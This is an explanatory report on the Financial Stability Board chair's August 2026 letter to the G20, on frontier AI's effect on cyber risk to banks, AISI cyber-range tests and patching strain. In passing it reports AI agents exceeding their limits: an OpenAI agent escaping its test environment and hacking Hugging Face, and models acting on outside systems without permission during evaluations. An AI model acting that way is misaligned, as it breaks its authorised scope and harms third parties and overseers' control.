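# The Financial Stability Board's August 2026 warning to the G20 about frontier AI

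## The Financial Stability Board and what the letter says

On 31 August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that watches for dangers to the world's financial system, published a two-page letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned that the most capable new AI models could make cyberattacks on banks and their suppliers faster, more widespread and cheaper. He also warned that the high prices of AI companies, at a time when investors were borrowing more to buy shares, could make a fall in the markets worse.

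The letter is dated 28 August, as the law firm note *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (A&O Shearman, 2026) confirms. The FSB released it on 31 August, the first day of its addressees' two-day meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. Press reports use both dates for the letter.

### A body that can advise but not order

The G20, or Group of Twenty, is a forum of large economies. Their presidents and prime ministers meet at a yearly summit, which the United States was due to host in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Their finance ministers and central bank governors meet separately, in the G20's "finance track". According to the U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026), the finance track's meeting in Asheville was its second of the year.

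The G20's leaders created the FSB from the older Financial Stability Forum in April 2009, during the global financial crisis, and gave it more members and a broader mandate. They endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh that September, according to The Global Treasurer's *G20 Endorses FSB's Charter to Promote Financial Stability* (2009). The FSB brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and the groups that write global standards for regulators. It has a small secretariat in Basel, Switzerland.

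Financial stability is the financial system's ability to keep making payments, lending and insuring through a shock. Share prices can fall a long way without any loss of stability, as long as banks keep lending and payments keep clearing. In a November 2025 letter to the G20's leaders, Bailey called the supply of credit "a critical test of financial stability" and judged that the large shocks of recent years had left it mostly intact (Financial Stability Board, 2025).

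The FSB coordinates, monitors and recommends, but it cannot compel its members to act. Its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations", according to a notice at the front of its June consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Members have used that freedom to delay reforms. In an October 2025 letter (Financial Stability Board, 2025), Bailey told ministers that they had still not fully carried out reforms agreed after the 2008 crisis, including the Basel III bank capital rules, and that he saw rising concern that the will to do so was weakening.

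The FSB's texts can also gain some force through supervisors. The law firm Linklaters (2026), writing about the June paper, expected that supervisors might come to use the FSB's voluntary practices to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations. This would affect banks and insurers, but not the companies that build AI models, which are outside the FSB's membership and which financial supervisors generally do not oversee. After a push from Bailey, described in City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*, the FSB arranged for the AI company Anthropic to brief it on what the company's Mythos model had revealed about weaknesses in the financial system.

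Bailey wrote the August letter as chair of the FSB, a post he took up on 1 July 2025 and in which he can only try to persuade. He is also governor of the Bank of England, which supervises British banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and can order them to change. As governor, Bailey (2026) wrote on 9 July to Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, that frontier AI and cybersecurity were "an area of keen interest for the Bank and PRA".

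### From the war to the stock market

Most topics in the letter do not concern AI models. Bailey began with the conflict in the Middle East. According to a summary by the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), he judged that the financial system had absorbed the shock so far, but that energy costs were still adding to inflation, borrowing had become more expensive and prices were volatile again in several markets.

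He then discussed government bonds, or sovereign debt. Governments were selling a lot of them and for shorter terms, which meant they would have to borrow again sooner, at whatever interest rates applied then. Some investors in these markets were also using more borrowed money. Phoebe Seers of Reuters noted that the US Treasury had stepped in during August to cap long-term bond yields, which had reached their highest level in decades.

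Bailey turned next to private credit, which consists of loans to companies from funds and other non-banks that are not publicly traded. He pointed to the loans' ties with the rest of the financial system, how little outsiders can see of them, and liquidity mismatch, where a fund lets its investors withdraw money sooner than its borrowers have to repay it. Some funds had faced this problem by the spring. In an April letter to the same ministers, Bailey described a rise in withdrawal requests and cases in which funds had enforced their limits on them (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

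Bailey also considered asset prices stretched, especially for AI-related investments, meaning that they were high compared with the profits companies earn or can reasonably expect. Given all this, he saw markets as vulnerable to a "potentially disorderly correction that could spread across borders". A correction is a fall from prices that were too high. It becomes disorderly when some holders have to sell at any price and there are few buyers, so prices fall faster and further than the original bad news would justify.

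Bailey had given versions of these warnings before. Seers picked out the newer concern, rising leverage in the stock market. Leverage is the use of borrowed money, or of contracts called derivatives that have a similar effect, to hold more assets than one's own money would buy. It is measured as assets divided by own money. An investor who puts in $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares has leverage of three. If the shares fall by 10%, the investor loses $30, or 30% of their own money. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) quoted Bailey calling rising leverage "a feature of a maturing financial cycle". He added that it can strengthen a rise in prices and deepen a fall.

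He saw it growing among hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for large investors, and in leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which promise a multiple of the daily return on an index or a share, such as two or three times. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reported that he was also uneasy about small investors following momentum strategies, which involve buying what has recently risen. Investors who use these strategies tend to hold the same shares at the same time.

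Bailey wrote that the problem "is not simply that investors are borrowing more" but that leverage was interacting with high valuations and with the concentration of the market in a few companies. Gizmodo's *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy* quotes the passage. He singled out "the increasing cross-investment" between AI companies and hyperscalers, the handful of firms that run the largest cloud computing businesses. Cross-investment means these companies own stakes in, lend to and buy from one another.

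The press release that the Financial Stability Board (2026) issued with the letter uses the milder phrase "AI-related optimism" and leaves out the letter's more concrete claim about cross-investment. Optimism can lift the shares of companies that have no dealings with each other. Cross-investment ties companies together through stakes, loans and orders, so one company's trouble can cause losses at another.

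Bailey ended this discussion by saying that he remained concerned about "a large shock or combination of shocks" setting off several weaknesses at once. He called these weaknesses "vulnerabilities", but a page later he used the same word for software errors that an attacker can exploit.

### Frontier AI, in three paragraphs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term covers different systems from one year to the next. An earlier UK government discussion paper gave examples of frontier AI systems that could write fluent text, translate, summarise documents and write working code from plain instructions. By August 2026, Bailey was referring to models that could also carry out attacks.

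His discussion of them comes last and runs to three paragraphs, according to the blogger elmerdata's *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*. He stated some of it as fact. He wrote that frontier models were "showing increasingly sophisticated autonomy and problem-solving abilities ...", and that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy them. He also wrote that the financial system was highly interconnected and that the risks would "not respect national borders". A country with weak defences or slow recovery could therefore become a problem for others.

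Bailey cited "recent developments" without saying which. Gizmodo took him to mean Mythos and an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The timing makes that plausible, but Fitzgerald (2026) noted in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* that Bailey did not directly address the Hugging Face break-in.

Bailey switched to conditional verbs when he described the harm itself. Frontier AI "may have the ability materially to alter" the speed, reach and cost of attacks, which "could undermine market confidence system-wide". Both the change in attacks and its effect on confidence are uncertain, and the loss of confidence he describes would extend beyond the firms under attack. In financial usage, "materially" means enough to affect a decision, so a material change need not be enormous.

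Bailey then added that the danger arises "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers", a qualification that elmerdata thought readers would be quick to skip. A critical third party is an outside supplier, such as a cloud company, whose failure would disrupt many financial firms at once. Bailey was worried about better-equipped attackers targeting a financial system that relies on a few shared suppliers, which is a narrower claim than that AI helps hackers. He also wrote that the same models offered "significant opportunities" to strengthen defence, which much of the coverage left out.

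"For the financial system," Bailey wrote, "the most immediate concern" was the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk. He seems to have meant that helping attackers is the most immediate of the ways frontier models might affect finance, because the sentence comes straight after the one that introduces those models. Seers reported it as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system, ahead of war, debt and everything else. That reading is possible, but it fits less well with a two-page letter that gives so much space to bonds, loans and shares.

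### What he asked for

Bailey made one large request of governments, in very general terms. He wrote that taking "appropriate steps to support safe and responsible model release and deployment" around the world "should in my view be a priority" (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He did not specify the steps in that sentence, and "in my view" marks the request as the chair's own opinion, which carries less weight than an agreed FSB recommendation. It was also an odd request to make of finance ministers and central bank governors, who run budgets, interest rates and bank supervision. In most governments, other departments would decide whether an AI company may release a model. The ministers could raise the matter with colleagues at home, but few of them could settle it in Asheville.

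The requests to industry are more specific. They are addressed to financial firms, technology providers and financial market infrastructures, which are the payment systems, clearing houses and exchanges that firms share. ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) and others printed the passage. Bailey wanted these organisations to get better at managing software flaws and at responding to and recovering from attacks. He wanted them to be able to restore critical systems and data "from 'bare metal'", which means rebuilding everything on empty machines, assuming the attacker has ruined or tampered with the old systems and data. He also wanted them to prepare for disruption that hits several firms, or a supplier they share, at once.

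Supervisors have been asking for the first of these for years, as elmerdata pointed out. Planning for simultaneous disruption is more demanding. A bank can rehearse the loss of its own data centre alone, but it needs others to rehearse for a day when its competitors, its cloud provider and the payment system are all in trouble too, because what it should do depends on what they can still do.

Bailey also told firms and authorities to expect more software flaws and "a faster pace of patching" (a patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw). He warned that hurried patching can cause new problems if testing and recovery do not keep up.

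He promised very little action by the FSB itself, which is "looking at what steps it can take, within its mandate and expertise". elmerdata called this the standard formula for not having decided yet. He announced no rule, stress test or data collection.

### How AI moved up the chair's letters

Bailey's first letter as chair, which the Financial Stability Board (2025) published in July 2025, does not mention artificial intelligence. The key risks he named were the growth of finance outside the banks, the spread of private finance and the use of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. He came closest to AI in a passing reference to "the emergence of new technologies".

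Bailey's October 2025 letter gave AI its own section, which covered it as a tool that financial firms were adopting. He listed the weaknesses that adoption could aggravate, including cyber risk and dependence on outside suppliers, and submitted a report on how authorities might measure adoption. He wrote that their monitoring was still at an early stage. He also warned that high asset prices left markets open to a "disorderly adjustment", but did not connect this to AI. His November letter to the G20's leaders again omitted AI.

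By the time of Bailey's letter of 13 April 2026, the war in the Middle East had become the main concern. He feared a "double or triple 'whammy'" in which several financial weaknesses gave way together. He mentioned AI only as an example of stretched prices, describing an industry that needed very large investment while its future returns were uncertain. He did not mention AI and cyberattacks, although Anthropic unveiled Mythos the same month.

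The financial half of the August letter largely continues April's warnings about bonds, private credit, AI share prices and the risk of several things going wrong together. April also covered leverage, but mainly in government bond markets and among non-banks generally. The cyber half is a change. In October 2025 Bailey was concerned about the risks banks might create for themselves by using AI. Ten months later he was concerned that outsiders might use it against banks, which led him to ask about the release of the models, over which neither banks nor the FSB have much say. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* fairly called the focus on AI a departure from his previous two letters.

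### Headlines that outran the text

Central Banking reported in its headline that AI could crash the financial system, and Vasques and Gizmodo both referred in theirs to a threat to "the global economy", but Bailey wrote neither. CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* went further, reporting that he had warned AI could "trigger a global economic downturn". It also quoted him as calling frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective". That quotation appears to join parts of two separate sentences, and Bailey was describing frontier AI's effect on cyber risk rather than frontier AI as a whole.

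Some coverage altered Bailey's message in smaller ways. ABA Banking Journal replaced his "materially" with "drastically", and both CIR Magazine and Regulation Tomorrow replaced it with "fundamentally". City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)* described a market correction set off by a slump in AI and technology shares. In the sentences that City AM and others quoted, Bailey didn't specify the first shock. He listed AI valuations and cross-investment among the things that could make a fall worse once it had begun. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* presented the request about model release as a call for testing and security checks before developers make powerful systems widely available. Bailey may well have meant that, but "appropriate steps" would also cover many other measures.

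The FSB contributed to this by opening its press release with frontier AI, which Bailey had put at the end of his letter. Headline writers have also sharpened his language on subjects other than AI. When he wrote of a "disorderly adjustment" in October 2025, Reuters headlined its story *G20 risk watchdog warns of potential for financial market crash* (2025).

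## How frontier AI changes the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks

Bailey wrote that frontier AI may alter "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the full sentence, which does not define the three terms. They make most sense as separate quantities. Speed is the time an attacker needs to get from finding a flaw to using it. Scale is the number of targets an attacker can work on at once. Economics is the cost of each attempt compared with what it is likely to bring in.

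### Speed and scale

To break into a company, an intruder has to find a weak point, work out how to use it, and then get from the first machine to the ones that matter. Human experts need many hours, days or weeks for this, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. (The institute, AISI for short, is the UK government body that tests frontier models.)

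Defenders depend on that delay. When a software company publishes a patch, it also reveals that the old version has a flaw, and its customers have until the first working attack to install the fix. Suppose a bank needs two weeks to test and install a patch. If attackers need a month to develop an attack, the bank is protected in time. If they need only a day, it is exposed for thirteen days. Installing the patch faster would shorten that exposure, but it carries risks of its own.

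In an earlier forecast covering the period to 2027, the UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said system owners were already racing to patch known flaws before attackers could use them. It expected AI tools to make attackers better at exploiting these flaws, which would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest patches.

Skilled labour has always limited the scale of cyberattacks. An AI agent, a model that plans and carries out a long task by itself using software tools, does not need a person at each step. According to The Next Web's commentary on the letter, *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, this removes the labour cost that limited how many targets an attacker could handle. An attacker can then run as many copies of the agent as the budget allows.

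For financial stability, scale probably matters more than speed. When one bank loses its systems for a week, its customers suffer, but other banks can still lend and make payments unless they are under attack too. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* describes a worst case of this kind from Britain's National Risk Register. Attackers overwrite the data held by financial infrastructure, and restoring the systems could take years. People who no longer trust their account balances withdraw their money, which threatens institutions that were not attacked.

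### What a cheaper attempt does

When attacks cost less, more targets become worth attacking. In a hypothetical case, an attack has a 5% chance of taking $1 million, so it brings in $50,000 on average. If the attempt costs $100,000, the attacker loses $50,000 on average, and a sensible criminal leaves the target alone. If the cost falls to $5,000, the attacker gains $45,000 on average, even though the target's defences have not changed.

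An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success multiplied by the prize exceeds the cost. With a 5% chance of success and a cost of $100,000, the prize has to be above $2 million. If the cost falls to $5,000, the prize only has to be above $100,000. Lower costs therefore make it profitable to attack small firms that were previously not worth attacking, some of which supply software or services to large ones.

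Lower costs also increase the scale of attacks. The $100,000 that used to buy one attempt now buys twenty. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

This sum leaves out other things criminals have to do, such as laundering the money and avoiding arrest, and AI helps less with those. It also leaves out attackers who work for a government, who may want to disrupt a country's payments whether or not they make a profit. Their staff is limited too, so AI would also let them make more attempts for the same effort.

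### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave a limited group of partners access for defensive use under a programme called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). The Next Web reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software.

AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But these challenges test one skill at a time, and a real attack needs dozens of steps in the right order.

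The second kind of test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimated would require 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

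AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving near the cap, so AISI expected that a higher limit would have produced better results. The score therefore partly reflects the limit AISI chose.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the institute's post as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts each, luck could account for some of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. Luck is a less likely explanation for the Cooling Tower result, since no model had ever passed that range, as The Decoder noted.

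AISI acknowledged that these ranges were easy. They had no defenders and lacked security tools that many companies have, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI also gave the models network access at the start. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once inside their networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended companies, which presumably include most large banks.

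Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group that compiled the public evidence on Mythos, reported one of their better arguments, which was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe had followed its launch. This is fair evidence that releasing one such model doesn't lead straight to disaster, but weaker evidence that the capability was unimpressive. If two companies had reached the same level within months of each other, restricting one model would gain less time than Anthropic hoped.

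### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. The range represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find a way through that the designers did not know about.

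OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished; a technical fault unrelated to the model ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all of them only about 3% of the time.

The researchers also measured time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, roughly 60% less on both measures than GPT-6 Astra's medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Many headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some also compared that time with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9 pointed out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time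 needed to write it. Nobody has published how long a human team would need.

The $168 covers only AISI's use of the model on one small network, so it isn't directly comparable to the $5,000 in the example above. A criminal would also pay for failed attempts on other targets, for avoiding detection, and for turning stolen access into money.

AISI seemed most struck that the two Astra models did what it called "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and making their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. Defences that recognise known techniques are less useful against an attacker that can devise new ones.

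The result has several limits, and Thesis9 set them out carefully:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. Someone using the public version would have to get past these.
- Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team watching for intruders, so AISI did not learn whether the models could stay hidden or cause damage on a live network.
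- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search through, and also fewer ways in.

AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test required. The models can probably do more than Zero Energy required, but a bank with a good security team would probably be harder to break into than Zero Energy was. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own scale, and AISI considered the results consistent with that rating.

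Between April and the start of December, AISI's best published result rose from 3 in 10 on a weakly defended network with a planted way in to 12 in 12 on a harder network without one. The institute couldn't quantify how much harder the second network was. Tokenfeed, a minor outlet, reported that AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber capability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight. Capability has no natural unit, so any such figure depends heavily on how it is measured. Events suggest that AISI's own forecasts were too low. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quoted, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

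The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told all organisations that their risks had changed. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours.

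The strongest models have also acted on outside organisations' systems without permission when no criminal was involved. The Record reported that this happened during evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI.

### What happened after the letter

When Bailey wrote, most of the evidence came from laboratories. Software companies were issuing more patches, but at the start of September The Record reported no widespread attacks using the newly disclosed flaws.

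On 3 November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He pointed to large technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, who had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks.

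Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC changed its message and reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, affecting organisations in several sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributed the rise to software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences. Attackers had taken it over and were running it on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models, with access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such tool in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using that tool.

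The two statements are probably about different kinds of attack, although they appear to conflict because the rise reported on 24 November had supposedly begun in September. Early in November, officials were looking for attacks that used the many flaws AI had newly uncovered. The NCSC then described attackers using AI to help them exploit old weaknesses. This also means that the autumn's attacks are weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra could do in the wrong hands, since the attackers were mostly making do with cheaper tools.

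Companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from 10. The average from April to August was about 190 a month. The total for those 16 days in October was two-thirds of the total for the entire previous fiscal year. The cases since April involved the data of a cumulative 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, because many people were counted more than once.

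*Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 12 October politicians in Japan's ruling party were speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space". The government promised emergency measures at the end of the month.

The size of the increase is well documented, but it is unclear how much of it AI caused. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) described many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. However, the figures count all reported cases of unauthorised access, whatever the method, and reports may come some time after the break-in. Even so, a fivefold jump in the daily rate within a few weeks is hard to explain unless attackers' capabilities changed, and the timing fits the NCSC's account.

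This evidence bears only indirectly on finance, which was Bailey's subject. The Japanese figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies. *Puluhan Juta Data Pelanggan Bocor di Jepang, AI Disorot* (Jumali, 2026), an Indonesian news article, described the attacks in Japan and South Korea as a threat to banks, among others, and the International Monetary Fund had warned earlier in the year that AI was already fuelling attacks on financial institutions. Confirmed cases are much harder to find. The clearest is Sony Life Insurance, which announced on 28 October that an intruder might have obtained personal data. Xinhua's account does not link the intrusion to AI, and a possible leak of customer data is far less serious than an insurer being unable to pay claims.

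The gap has at least two possible explanations. Banks spend heavily on security and may have kept the attackers out, or they may have suffered intrusions that they reported to their supervisors but not to the public. Only the first would count against Bailey's warning, and outsiders have little way to tell the two apart.

### Familiar attacks and shared tools

The NCSC has issued some of the strongest warnings, but it also provides some of the best evidence against alarm. It wrote in the November post that none of the weaknesses attackers were using in the autumn was new, and that good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. This includes ordinary measures such as installing updates, controlling who has access to what, and keeping logs. The AI tools also generated a lot of visible activity on the networks they attacked, so defenders who were watching could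 spot them easily.

Horne similarly said that AI had not created new ways to attack. The National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, forecasts that attackers will pursue the same goals with more speed, scale and efficiency. On this view, AI mainly threatens banks that were already at risk because their basic security was poor.

Defenders can use the same models. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the AI Security Institute and the NCSC, suggests using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection. The FSB is examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models to defend themselves.

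Defenders have some advantages. A company can search its own code, which outsiders often cannot see, and it can do so openly and with the developer's help. Once it patches a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against updated systems. Programmes such as Project Glasswing also give defenders lawful access to models that criminals do not have. The thousand fixes in the Linux kernel could therefore be good news, because each removed a flaw that an attacker might otherwise have found first.

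Much of this is right, and it makes the more dramatic readings of Bailey's letter hard to defend. The error is in assuming that whatever can be prevented will be.

### Who gains first

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture and a co-author of the November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Martin's reason is that automatic, AI-run defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can still make money with an immature tool that fails on nineteen companies and works on the twentieth. But an equally unreliable tool would soon cause problems for a bank that let it change its payment systems.

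An attacker also needs only one way in, while a defender who has found a flaw still has to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine that needs it, including those that belong to customers and suppliers. AI has made finding flaws much faster and may speed up writing patches, but testing and installing them depend on people, maintenance schedules and old equipment. Even a thousand fixes in a month protect only those who install them, and attackers can study each published fix to learn where to look.

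The earlier calculation shows why current good practice may no longer be enough. Security measures lower an attacker's chance of success. When an attempt cost $100,000 and the prize was $1 million, attacking a firm was profitable only if that chance exceeded 10%. At $5,000 per attempt, the threshold falls to 0.5%, so the same kinds of defence must fail about twenty times less often. Organisations that have tolerated known weaknesses for years, as Horne complained, are far from meeting that standard.

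The current tools are noisy, which helps defenders detect them. AISI has not tested this advantage, because nobody was monitoring its ranges for attacks. The NCSC cautioned that the advantage might not last if the makers of the next tools put more effort into stealth. For now it favours large banks, which can pay people to watch their networks around the clock. It helps a small supplier with a few IT staff much less, even if several large banks depend on that supplier.

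The length of the attackers' advantage depends on how quickly organisations can fix their existing weaknesses. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said the timeline for AI's effect on attack and defence was "not years, it is months". The NCSC judged that by 2028 attackers would probably be using AI at scale against known flaws in ageing technology across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The owners of these systems have yet to fix the flaws or replace the equipment.

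## Why faster patching can itself disrupt banks

The NCSC wants organisations to patch flaws within hours, and a bank that patches too slowly may let an attacker in. But a patch changes a program that people are using, and some changes go wrong. A bank that patches too hastily may stop its own payments. Such failures are the "operational and resilience challenges" that Bailey mentioned in the letter, as Muncaster reported.

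### The path of a patch

A patch begins when somebody, increasingly with the help of AI, finds a flaw in a piece of software and reports it to the supplier. The supplier then has to reproduce the problem, write a fix and check it on every version that customers still run. This can be quick. cPanel's notice *CVE-2026-41940* describes a flaw in how its web server management software checks users' identities. The company released updates in April 2026, about 28 hours after confirming the report.

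The bank then has to find out which of its machines run the affected software. Its staff install the patch on a test copy of the system and check that payments and balances are still correct, both there and in other programs that exchange data with the system. A manager approves the change and picks a time for it, traditionally a night or a weekend. Staff patch a few machines, watch them for a while and then patch the rest. They also need a way to undo the change, usually by going back to the previous version. This becomes harder once the new version has processed real payments, because the bank has to keep the records of those payments when it goes back.

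AI has shortened the first step most, but it also leaves less time for the last, because it helps attackers work backwards from a published fix to the flaw. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, reports that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a flaw-research programme, thinks AI is better at this than at finding flaws in programs whose code is secret. WordPress, which many websites run on, issued an emergency patch on 17 July. Attackers were using the flaw roughly 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

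A bank can hardly take an important system through every step in 90 minutes. To go faster, it has to cut testing, stop waiting for a quiet hour or install the patch everywhere at once. The last option is especially risky. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

Old technology makes safe patching harder. Many banks keep their accounts on core systems that are decades old, and have since connected them to mobile apps, fraud checks and payment networks. Few employees may still understand the oldest code, so the effects of even a small change are hard to predict. Some suppliers no longer issue patches for such old products. Banks can replace them, but that is a much bigger change than a patch. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform in April 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts,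 and the bank did not return to normal until December.

Banks also have fewer quiet hours in which to install patches. Instant payment services run day and night, so a bank has to either interrupt them or run two copies of the system and patch one while the other processes payments. Running two copies costs more, and for a time the old and new versions have to work together on the same data.

### More changes, less testing

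Suppose a bank makes 200 changes a month and 0.5% of them fail. It can expect one failure a month. If it makes 1,000 changes a month, it can expect five failures at the same failure rate, or ten if hurried testing doubles the rate to 1%. If each failure takes three hours to fix, ten failures mean 30 hours of disruption a month instead of three, although customers would not notice all of it.

Patching at the old pace has a drawback too, because more flaws are open at once when new ones arrive faster. The number open at any moment is the number arriving per day multiplied by the days the bank takes to fix each one. With 200 new flaws in a 30-day month and 15 days to fix each, about 100 are open at a time. With 1,000 a month and the same repair time, about 500 are open. To get back to 100, the bank would have to fix each flaw in three days.

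Whether a bank should spend another week testing a patch depends on the system. Suppose a failed patch to a public website would cost the bank $1 million, and a break-in through that website would cost it $100 million. If the extra week cuts the chance of a failed patch from 1% to 0.5%, it saves $5,000 on average. The delay is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 1 in 20,000. The bank should not count on that when attackers move as fast as they did against WordPress.

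For a core payment system deep inside the bank's network, a failed patch might cost $50 million. The same week of testing then saves $250,000 on average, so the bank could accept an added break-in risk of up to 1 in 400. The delay is also easier to justify here because an attacker would first have to get through several other systems.

Banks can also use a firewall rule to block attacks while they test a patch. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress sites, gave its paying customers a rule against the July flaw on the day the patch was released, according to its *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Such a rule blocks the attack without changing the vulnerable program, but it can miss variations of the attack, so it is a poor substitute for the patch.

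### The patch wave

In May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovered flaws that had been in software for years (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). He called it a "forced correction" of technical debt, the fixes that companies put off in order to ship software quickly (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*). At the time, Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* left open whether Mythos would change how people find flaws or was "a load of hot air".

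The number of flaws Microsoft fixed each month had risen sharply by autumn 2026. A year earlier, it was fixing around 100 a month, as Krebs reported in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). It fixed about 900 in September 2026, more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to over 5,160, according to Greig (2026) in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*. About two-thirds of that total came in those three months. Microsoft gives AI much of the credit for finding the flaws.

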